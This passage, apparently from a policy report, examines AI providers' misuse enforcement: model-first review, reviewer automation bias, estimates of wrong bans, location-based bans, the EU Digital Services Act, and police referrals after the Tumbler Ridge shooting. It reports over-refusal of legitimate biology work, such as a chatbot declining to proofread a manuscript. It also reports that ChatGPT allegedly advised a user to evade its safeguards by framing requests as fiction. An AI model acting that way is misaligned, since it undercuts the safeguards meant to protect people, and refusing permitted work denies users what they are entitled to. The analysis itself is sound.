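| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial of AI-supported cancer screening, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, as a measure of what screening missed. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse by this measure, but did not establish that it was better. These results also don't show whether finding the additional cancers saves lives.

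The MASAI trial is the best evidence that a provider can save review time by giving second readers only to high-risk cases. But the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so some of the improvement may have come from those marks rather than from the sorting.

Cancer screening differs from an AI provider's search for misuse in several ways. At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, whereas no person reviews most accounts on a service with 100 million users. A missed tumour is usually found later in the same patient, so the researchers could count interval cancers. But a missed attacker may move to another service, give up, or succeed without anyone learning which AI model helped.

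Unlike tumours, attackers can also change their behaviour to get a lower score. They can open several accounts, see which ones avoid a ban, and copy whatever worked. A provider that gives low-scoring cases less attention should therefore still send a small random share of them to two reviewers, and should expect its measured accuracy to decline unless it keeps updating the scores.

### When an AI model reviews first

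AI providers increasingly have a model review each case before a person does, as in OpenAI's cascade. If the model judges each account afresh, a long run of harmless cases should not make it more likely to miss a rare harmful one. The human reviewer still has to decide how much to trust the model, and can trust it too little or too much.

Airport screeners who work with automatic explosives detectors face the same choice. Huegli (2021) compared three such systems in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* and found that whether screeners acted on an alarm depended on how likely it was to be real. Huegli recommends giving screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of the alarmed bags contain explosives. At the fictional service, only 6.7% of the accounts in the top queue are dangerous, so reviewers would soon learn that dismissing a flag is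 nearly always right. The service should tell reviewers what precision to expect and list what they must check before dismissing a flag.

Reviewers can also make mistakes by trusting an automated system too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

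An account summary could mislead a reviewer more easily than a rating on a scan, because the reviewer may read the summary instead of the conversations. If the model's summary describes a hospital intrusion as "authorised security testing", the reviewer may never open the messages that show otherwise. Reviewers of high-risk cases should read the key passages and record a judgement before they see the model's recommendation. This takes longer, so the provider could reserve it for cases that might end in a ban for dangerous use.

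The provider can measure how often reviewers defer to the model by inserting test cases with a deliberately wrong recommendation. Suppose the fictional service inserts 40 dangerous accounts, each with a model note describing it as harmless, and reviewers overrule only eight of the notes. Reviewers would then be catching a fifth of such errors, so the service should not count human review as an independent safeguard.

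## Wrong bans and what appeals reveal

Reviewers and software both make mistakes, so providers ban some users for violations they did not commit. Appeals are the main public evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic has published appeal figures since the second half of 2024. An overturn is an appeal that ends with the provider lifting the ban.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
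|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The percentages are approximate, because someone banned in December may appeal in January. Even so, the last row stands out because bans rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, while overturns rose 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded as often as in the second half of 2025, Anthropic would have lifted about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. The company may have banned more people by mistake, judged appeals more generously or corrected one large error, and the totals fit all three explanations.

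### From 42,000 wrong bans to 1.2 million

The latest figures allow two simple estimates of how many bans were wrong. If everyone banned by mistake appealed and won, and nobody else won an appeal, 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, or 0.37%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 10.6% of all bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million.

The low estimate assumes that everyone banned by mistake appeals, but many will not bother, because a casual user can open another account or switch to a rival chatbot in a few minutes. The high estimate assumes that guilty and innocent users are equally likely to appeal. But people who use a program to register accounts in bulk have little reason to contest each ban, so bans that are not appealed are probably correct more often than bans that are.

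The fictional service shows how far off both estimates can be. Its software bans 999,000 accounts for low-harm violations, 99,000 of them by mistake. Suppose 10% of the wrongly banned users and 2% of the real violators appeal, and staff lift 70% of the wrong bans and 5% of the correct bans they review. The service receives 27,900 appeals and lifts 7,830 bans. The two methods would give estimates of 7,830 and about 280,000 wrong bans, when the true number is 99,000.

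A better estimate needs two further quantities:

wrong bans = overturns that correct a mistake ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

If three-quarters of Anthropic's 42,000 overturns corrected a mistake, 20% of wrongly banned users appealed, and 70% of those who appealed won, there were 225,000 wrong bans. If instead only 5% appealed and half of them won, there were 1.26 million, so even the high estimate is not a maximum. Anthropic does not publish the share of wrongly banned users who appeal or the share of those appeals that succeed, and it could not learn either from appeals alone.

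### Lenient overturns and mistaken rejections

Staff may overturn a ban on appeal even when the user broke a rule. They may decide that the violation deserved only a warning, or give a first offender another chance. Such decisions can be sensible, but they raise the overturn rate without revealing any wrong bans.

Companies can also reject appeals by mistake. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, records that a fault incorrectly suspended some accounts on 5 June 2026. OpenAI announced that it had restored access less than five hours after identifying the problem. But in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, rvarella complained that the company was still denying appeals, and support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, support staff suggested that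 OpenAI might have processed one user's appeal before the fix. Their reply dated the mass suspension to 5 July, probably a mistake for 5 June.

A low overturn rate is poor evidence that a provider's bans are accurate. When a provider restores accounts in bulk, the corrections may never enter its appeal figures. Unanswered appeals lower the rate because they count as appeals but cannot count as overturns. A provider could also lower the rate by rejecting more appeals or making the appeal form harder to find.

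### Checking a random sample of bans

A provider can measure wrong bans much more directly by drawing a random sample of banned accounts and judging them again. The work has five steps:

1. Draw the sample from all bans, whether or not the users appealed, with a separate sample for each type of violation.
2. Mix in accounts that the provider did not ban, including some that look suspicious.
3. Remove the original decision, the detector's score and any note from the first reviewer.
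4. Have two people who did not work on the case judge each account independently, with a third to settle disagreements.
5. Compare the violation they find, if any, with the one recorded for the ban.

The second and third steps make the review blind. Reviewers who know that a colleague banned an account may look for reasons to agree, as the radiologists in the automation experiment did with ratings they were told came from an AI.

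Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 bans could show whether Anthropic's low or high estimate of wrong bans is closer to the truth. Reviewers would expect to find about four wrong bans if the low estimate were correct and about 106 if the high one were. If each account were read twice, at half an hour per reading, the review would take 1,000 hours, or six people's work for a month. That is little effort for a company that bans 11.4 million accounts in half a year. Separate samples for different kinds of bans matter because a large wave of fake registrations, nearly all correctly banned, could otherwise hide a high error rate among biologists. Bans for dangerous use are so few that the provider can check them all.

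The second reviewers will also make mistakes. If they recognised 90% of wrong bans but also cleared 5% of real violators, 13.4% of the fictional service's bans would look wrong, when the true figure is 9.9%. The provider can measure these errors by adding cases with known answers, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction.

A more serious limit of blind review is that the provider's file may not contain the fact that would clear the user. A security tester, for example, may have a signed contract that never appeared in a chat. The provider should therefore invite a random subset of banned users to explain themselves, instead of waiting for appeals. It should also trace each wrong ban to its cause. If 40 of the 100 wrong bans in a sample came from one faulty rule, the provider can recheck every ban that relied on that rule, including those of users who never appealed.

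### People whose work resembles an attack

Wrong bans fall most heavily on people whose ordinary work produces the same signals as misuse, and security work is the clearest example. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a security tester with 12 years' experience describes two warnings from OpenAI. The company lifted the first after he explained his work but upheld the second, although he says all his tools ran on authorised systems. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of security staff attributes their ban to pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what the recruiter took to be a standard reply.

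A ban can also affect more than chat access. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, chasepd reports losing Claude.ai, the desktop app and API access over legitimate security work, and says Anthropic also barred his phone number. Almost two months after he appealed, he had received only an automated message.

These are the users' own accounts, and a guilty user would also claim to be innocent, so they can illustrate how a wrong ban could happen but not how often it does.

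Biology cases are harder to judge, even with the whole file. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had banned accounts linked to several research projects with possible weapons uses. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company stressed that work on a new vaccine can look much like work on a weapon, and said it had erred on the side of caution. In one case, a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which in this case meant giving the chikungunya virus new abilities. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims.

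The same scientists had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and, according to Anthropic, disguised the purpose of their research. If they turned out to be developing vaccines, banning them for weapons work would have been wrong, but banning them for using the service from a blocked region would still have been correct. A provider that records only "policy violation" as the reason for a ban cannot tell these two kinds of ban apart, so it cannot calculate its error rate for either.

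Biologists who have not been banned still lose some use of the models. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist answering the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine describes how safeguards restricted the work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a doctoral student in immunology complains that ChatGPT would not even proofread a manuscript.

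Some of these users can prove their innocence more easily than others. A tester can show a contract and a biologist can show a grant or a safety approval, but a novelist writing about a plague may have only a draft, which an attacker could generate in minutes. Reviewers therefore have to judge fiction mostly by its content, for instance by whether it has far more technical detail than a reader would need.

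### People judged by their location or network

Location rules can also produce wrong bans, because a provider usually infers a user's location from indirect evidence such as an IP address. A resident of a supported country may connect through an employer's server in an unsupported country, or share a network with someone the provider has banned.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes complaints from Russian citizens who uploaded their passports for an identity check. One paying user, who lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa, said he was banned immediately after the upload, and others in Georgia and Armenia reported the same. Anthropic's published rule concerned location and did not mention nationality. The company had not commented, so the cause of the bans remained unclear.

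EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some Chinese citizens lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others who did so kept theirs. Under the policy in force since 12 November 2026, eligibility depends on the user's location and on who owns the user's company.

A passport is evidence of where someone lives, but a poor basis for a ban. Suppose a provider does not serve a certain country, and nine in ten people who verify with that country's passport live there. Banning them all would be right 90% of the time, as accurate as the fictional service's bans for spam. But it would exclude every citizen of that country who lives abroad, and none of them could avoid the mistake by behaving differently. The provider could instead ask for a residence permit or a recent bill, although recent arrivals may have neither.

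### When a whole organisation loses access

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company based in Argentina. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's only explanation was an email saying Belo had breached the usage policy, without saying which rule it had broken or how. To appeal, Belo had to fill in a Google Form. Staff lost the conversation histories and software connections they relied on. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the suspension was apparently a false positive. The case had drawn wide attention by then, so we can't tell how quickly an unknown company would have regained access.

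*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unconfirmed post by alpinisme, describes a similar case in which about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke to suspension emails, and even the account's administrators had no warning. Each email invited the recipient to appeal individually, so staff at first assumed the bans were personal. If all of them had appealed, one decision could have added about 70 appeals to Anthropic's total.

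Suspending an organisation for one member's conduct puts larger organisations at greater risk of suspension. If 1% of users commit low-harm violations, as at the fictional service, and violators are spread at random, a company with 60 users has a 45% chance of including at least one, and a company with 1,000 users almost certainly includes several. Anthropic's account-wide warnings to API customers are fair to large customers only if the thresholds rise with usage.

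A wrong ban also does more harm when it affects more people. Suppose the service suspects that a 60-person company is a front for a major intrusion. If missing the intrusion is as bad as wrongly banning 1,000 individuals, and wrongly suspending the company is as bad as wrongly banning 60, the threshold for suspension rises from 0.1% to 5.7%. The real harm of suspending the company may be greater than that of 60 separate bans, since colleagues can't cover for each other when everyone loses access at once.

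If one employee misuses the service, the provider can usually suspend that person and alert an administrator. Suspending everyone makes sense when the organisation itself appears to be breaking the rules, as with a business that resells access, or when an attacker controls the administrator's account. Anthropic now lets members of an organisation on hold request a review from the restricted account screen, which is clearer than using 70 separate forms.

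### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some rights when a service bans them, but the rights depend on the type of service. The text published by the Council of the European Union sets out duties in layers, and each row below adds to the one above it:

| Type of service | Main duties concerning bans |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary, meaning a service that transmits or stores users' information | Enforce its terms proportionately and with regard to users' rights. Unless it is a small company, report each year on complaints, reversals and the possible error rate of automated tools |
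| Hosting service, which stores information at a user's request | Give a clear and specific reason for a suspension, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and how to appeal |
| Online platform, which also spreads that information to the public | Accept free complaints for at least six months, decide them under qualified staff and not by software alone, and take part in outside dispute settlement |

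A platform must reverse a ban if the complaint shows that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". It may have to lift a ban on someone who did break a rule, which is another reason not to count every overturned ban as wrong. Users pay little or nothing to take a dispute to an outside body, but its decision does not bind either side.

The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who often post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform has to consider how much illegal content the person posted, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. It also has to consider what share of everything they posted was illegal, which protects heavy users.

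#### Which parts of a chatbot it covers

The complaint rules for platforms probably do not cover private conversations with a chatbot, because these do not reach the public. The rules might cover a feature for publishing chats or apps. Ordinary chat could still count as hosting, which would entitle users to a statement of reasons, but this is unsettled. Even then, a service would have to give one only when it objects to information the user provided, so a ban based purely on location might not require one.

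In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation clearly covers the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but leaves the status of ordinary chat open. OpenAI must meet extra duties on risk assessment and audits from January 2027. The designation does not by itself give banned users a right to complain, because that right applies to platforms, not search engines.

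Anthropic says its EU user numbers are well below the 45 million at which the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) begin. Its first DSA report, for May to December 2025, covers only some features of Claude.ai, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for Anthropic's bans as a whole. Anthropic says in the overview that the EU's reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

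Enforcement may make the duties clearer. Anthropic provides Claude.ai in the EU through an Irish company, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next* notes that Ireland's regulator has concentrated on statements of reasons and complaint systems. Where the complaint rules do apply, people use them heavily. According to Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge*, platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions on content or accounts since the law took effect. This shows that a working appeal system can correct mistakes on a very large scale, although the number, like Anthropic's count of overturned bans, is not an error rate.

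### How much to tell a banned user

A user in Georgia received a letter from Anthropic that mentioned "a large number of signals associated with your account" and said staff had confirmed them. It did not describe the signals or say which part of the policy he had broken. A user given so little detail can only respond with a general denial. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, hugodaniel had to guess why he was banned, and he suspected an experiment in which he passed one Claude session's errors to another.

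Providers have a reason to be vague about why they banned someone, because an attacker can use a precise explanation to avoid detection next time. In Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic says sophisticated actors already know it is looking for them and use biology's peaceful purposes to keep "plausible deniability". Telling such a person which phrase exposed the project would help them write a better cover story.

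However, vague ban explanations protect a provider less than they seem to. Someone with 20,000 accounts can learn what triggers a ban by seeing which accounts survive. An honest user with one account can't experiment this way, so withholding the reasons often hurts innocent users more than organised abusers.

How much a service should explain its bans depends on the harm involved. At the fictional service, 7% of wrong bans end in a successful appeal. Suppose clear explanations raised that to 27%, because more people appealed and argued better. For low-harm violations, this would correct 19,800 more wrong bans. If a missed violator counts as half a wrong ban, explaining would be worthwhile unless it helped more than 39,600 of the 900,000 real violators escape detection. For the 1,072 accounts left after the second stage of the cascade, explaining would correct only 200 more wrong bans. The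 harm would outweigh that benefit if explaining gave each of the 72 dangerous users even a 1 in 300 chance of escaping.

For most violations, the provider should name the rule, describe the conduct and give its date, but keep the detection signals and thresholds secret. A spammer learns little from being told "you sent 4,000 near-identical advertisements on 3 March", because they already know what they sent. The DSA requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", which appears to allow this approach.

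When a provider bans a user for suspected dangerous use, it may have to limit its explanation to the broad category of misuse. It can offset some of this unfairness on appeal by having a specialist who wasn't involved in the ban read the complete file, and by asking the user open questions about their work. A biologist could then describe a project and name a supervisor without learning which message was flagged.

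## When to report a user to the police

Someone planning violence can carry on after their account is banned. In a few cases, the provider therefore also reports the user to the police or another authority, which is called a referral. The decision that has drawn the most scrutiny concerned a user in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for activity involving gun violence. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user to them.

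On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later (Mother Jones, 2026). Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for detecting returning users had missed this account.

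OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers on 26 February that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, but would now refer the same account under its revised criteria (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

People who were at the school dispute the company's account of the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but executives responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs was involved or that public relations played any part. If the allegation is true, looser criteria for reporting would not fix the problem, because the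 investigators had already recommended telling the police under the old criteria.

The conversations may also have been hard to interpret. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. If she did, a reviewer would have had to judge whether she was dangerous or just writing a novel.

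### The old and new criteria

OpenAI told AP (2026) that its threshold in 2025 for reporting a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. When staff applied it to this account, they looked for signs of planning. The revised criteria still require such a risk, but reviewers can now find one even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

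The change makes sense because an attacker doesn't need to tell a chatbot when they plan to attack. But target, means and timing are the details that best distinguish a plan from an angry fantasy, so a rule that doesn't require them will cover more people who would never hurt anyone.

It is also unclear how the new criteria would have covered this account. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the danger in June 2025 was not imminent in the ordinary sense. Either OpenAI now reads "imminent" loosely, or the conversations contained something more alarming than the company has described. OpenAI did not answer Mother Jones' questions about how it assesses such cases.

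O'Leary's letter also committed OpenAI to setting up a direct contact with Canadian police, getting better at recognising banned users who return, and periodically checking the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Recognising returning users may matter as much as the new criteria, since this user came back after her ban.

### What hindsight hides

OpenAI already knew about the attack when it wrote that it would now refer this account. Judging the rule fairly requires knowing how many other accounts would meet its criteria even though no violence followed. OpenAI has not published that number.

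Deciding whether to refer a user for violence is harder than deciding whether to ban them, because a referral depends mainly on what the user might do next, while a ban depends on what they have already done. At the fictional service, strict reviewers confirm 55 accounts a month as dangerous, and 50 of them are. But the example also assumes that only 1 in 100 dangerous users would carry out an attack. If the service referred all 55, 91% of the referred users would have dangerous intent, but only 0.9% would carry out an attack, or about one in every 110 names the police received.

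The other referrals can still be useful, because some of those users may be committing a crime by making threats and others may need help. Even if they were not useful, 110 police inquiries could be justified if they stopped a massacre. Still, a provider that can recognise dangerous intent should not assume that it can predict violence.

A referral might not have prevented the attack, though hindsight makes it easy to assume that it would have. The police already knew the attacker. They had visited her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had seized guns from the home and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily.

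But the police could have combined the conversations with a history that OpenAI could not see. Suppose the conversations alone implied a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, and such a history was 20 times as common among attackers as among other people a provider reports. The history would raise the chance to about 2%, which might justify a much more careful look.

### What suicide prediction reveals about rare acts

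Researchers have tested predictions of suicide far more thoroughly than predictions of mass violence, because health records cover millions of people and death records show who died. In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 suicide prediction models in *JAMA Psychiatry*, from 17 studies of more than 14 million people. Most models had good overall accuracy, but for deaths by suicide, most had a precision of 1% or lower.

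Flags for suicide risk are unreliable for the same reason as flags for dangerous accounts, which is that the outcome is rare. Suppose 15 people in 100,000 die by suicide in a year, and a model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. About 1 in 400 flagged people would die by suicide that year. Newer methods have not solved this. In a 2025 *PLOS Medicine* review of 53 studies, Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine-learning models were still too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who should get treatment.

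Mass attacks are much rarer than suicides. If four people in a country of 40 million carried one out each year, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would flag more than 600,000 people for each attacker.

A provider can do better than that because some users describe what they intend, which is much stronger evidence than a diagnosis in a health record. Prediction also works better in groups where violence is common. In a 2012 *BMJ* paper, Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples of people assessed with risk tools, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. When the tools predicted violence, they were right in a median of 41% of cases. But about a quarter of the people in those samples went on to offend, a higher rate than any AI provider will find among its users.

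The two kinds of prediction also differ in the consequences of a false alarm. A patient wrongly flagged for suicide risk may get an unneeded call from a nurse, while a user wrongly reported for planning violence may get a visit from armed officers. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2025, when it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

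### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not reveal which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the number compared with earlier quarters.

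The figure also has no denominator. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in the spring of 2026, so 200 referrals is at most about one for every 4 million users. The number of accounts that OpenAI banned for violence or investigated in depth would be a more useful denominator. Referring 200 people out of 250 investigated would mean that OpenAI's threshold is low, while referring 200 out of 20,000 would mean that it is high and that the choice of whom to leave out matters far more.

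OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports on two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involved a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet, banning him from approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

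The case shows that a referral can cross borders and reach someone accused of a specific plan. But it is weak evidence about the 200 referrals because, according to those dates, the man entered custody around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. The lawyer's complaint also shows why a referral should include both sides of the conversation. A message can mean something quite different if the chatbot suggested the idea first.

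OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans for violence or any error rate.

### Weapons queries that OpenAI did not report

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

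Most of these people were probably curious, testing the chatbot's limits or writing fiction. But a rule based on imminence is a poor way to find the exceptions. A shooter can act within hours of getting a gun, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon may need months. The threat they pose would not count as imminent until very late, when stopping them would be hardest. For slow projects, a provider would do better to look at how persistent and capable the user is and whether they have expressed a wish to hurt people.

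A few hundred reports a year would not overwhelm a national police force. Suppose 300 users a year asked how to poison large numbers of people, and one was serious. At 20 hours per case, investigators would need 6,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year. That is little work to guard against a mass poisoning, but the police would also investigate 299 people who had no plan. A provider could reduce that number by reporting only users who kept trying after refusals or who named a victim.

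The company should also consider the model's answers to the user. Employees reportedly judged some of ChatGPT's answers detailed enough for a student to follow. The case for a referral is stronger when the user has already received real help, because a ban cannot undo it.

### How too many reports can hide the important ones

After Tumbler Ridge, providers have good reason to report more. Banks have faced similar pressure for decades, because many countries fine them if they fail to report suspicious transactions. Takáts modelled the effect of this pressure in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011).

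In the model, a bank watches transactions and reports some of them, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. A moderate fine makes the bank more careful, but a very high one makes it report transactions it barely suspects, and the strong suspicions become harder to find. If the bank reported every transaction, its reports would not help the government choose whom to investigate. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would bear some of the cost of useless reports.

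The same thing could happen at the fictional service. Suppose the police can investigate 100 of its referrals a month and have no way to tell which are the most serious:

| Accounts the service refers | Referrals | Dangerous users among them | Dangerous users the police investigate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Those that reviewers confirmed | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| All those left after the second stage | 1,072 | 72 | 6.7 |
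| All those flagged by the first stage | 100,090 | 90 | 0.09 |

If the service referred everyone its first stage flagged, it would report 40 more dangerous users, but the police would reach almost none of them. The service might still refer everyone if it were fined for each attacker it failed to report but not penalized for wrong referrals. Ranking the referrals by risk would avoid much of this loss, unless the service marked everything urgent to protect itself.

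#### How often bank reports are used

US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, 19 institutions said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of those reports.

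That figure probably makes the system look more wasteful than it is, because investigators can search the reports in a database without contacting the bank. Banks also have an interest in lighter reporting duties. In a survey of six federal agencies by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, about 72% of staff said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

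A database of reports is useful against money laundering because a report that nobody reads this year may support a case later. It would be much less useful against a threat of violence, because someone has to read the report before the attack. Over-reporting by AI providers is therefore likely to do more harm than over-reporting by banks.

### Child-abuse reports

AI providers already send many reports of apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That rate is roughly 300 times OpenAI's rate of referrals for violence in the third quarter.

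*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study of the tip line, draws on interviews with 66 people at online platforms, police forces, NCMEC and other organisations. Officers said they received more reports than they could investigate and had no reliable way to choose among them. Two reports could look the same on arrival, but one would lead nowhere and the other to a child who was still being abused. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%.

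Much of the trouble came from the poor quality of the reports, as well as their number. Many lacked the details needed to identify a suspect. Some platforms did not mark images that people were sharing widely out of outrage or as a bad joke. If a platform did not state that an employee had looked at a file, the police might need a warrant to open it. A provider can avoid several of these problems by having a person check the evidence and explain in a few sentences why the case is urgent.

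The tip line's total has since fallen, from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC let platforms combine many reports about one viral image. But detection continues to spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced a new detection tool and support for investigators. That support is important because better detection without more investigators only adds to the backlog of reports.

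#### A match is not a prediction

Anthropic's reports illustrate how much the type of evidence matters. The company sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them (84%) came from hash matching. This method recognises known images, so it doesn't require guessing what the user intends or will do.

Such a match can be reliable even though abuse images are rare. Suppose users uploaded a billion images and the software wrongly matched 1 in 10 million. That would produce 100 false matches, so more than 99% of 12,614 matches would be correct. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 would produce a million false flags from the same uploads.

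Anthropic's classifier for finding new abuse images accounted for 2,018 reports. It classifies images that nobody has catalogued, so it can make mistakes that hash matching cannot. In 2022, The New York Times described a San Francisco father whom Google had reported over photographs he took of his toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

Only 193 of Anthropic's reports, about 1% of the total, fell into its remaining category, which covers grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. These reports are the most similar to a referral for violence, because someone has to interpret what a user wrote. A provider's good record with tens of thousands of hash matches is therefore little evidence that its referrals for planned violence are accurate.

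Even when a match is correct, the police cannot always build a case. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained figures for 4,192 tips that NCMEC passed to Irish police in 2020. About 20% contained abuse material, and about 11% were false alarms. Many of the others concerned legal material or gave the police too little to act on.

### Should the law require referrals?

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that governments should require AI companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. A company may fear bad publicity if it reveals that it reads conversations, or lawsuits if it reports the wrong person. A legal duty would reduce the influence of these fears on the decision. It could also hold every provider to the same standard, so that whether a dangerous user is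 reported doesn't depend on which chatbot they chose.

Civil-liberties advocates object that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch users more closely. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, makes this case against Canada's proposed Bill C-34 in an article for the Epoch Times. He expects companies facing large penalties to send false positives to the police to be safe. The police might then obtain private conversations without the judge's permission they would otherwise need. He also expects people to avoid asking about terrorism, crime or their own mental health.

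Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremists, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the warnings they received. But he believes companies should be liable if their chatbots encourage violence. That liability would push a provider to improve its model's answers, whereas liability for failing to report a dangerous user would push it to report more people.

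Evidence from therapy gives reason to expect that some people would stop revealing violent plans to a chatbot if they knew it might report them. Since a California court decision in the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, many US states have required therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens. In a 2014 study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Edwards compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by 5%. This may be because patients hid violent thoughts or avoided therapy, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the result may not apply to chatbots, which do not treat their users.

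#### Canada's Bill C-34

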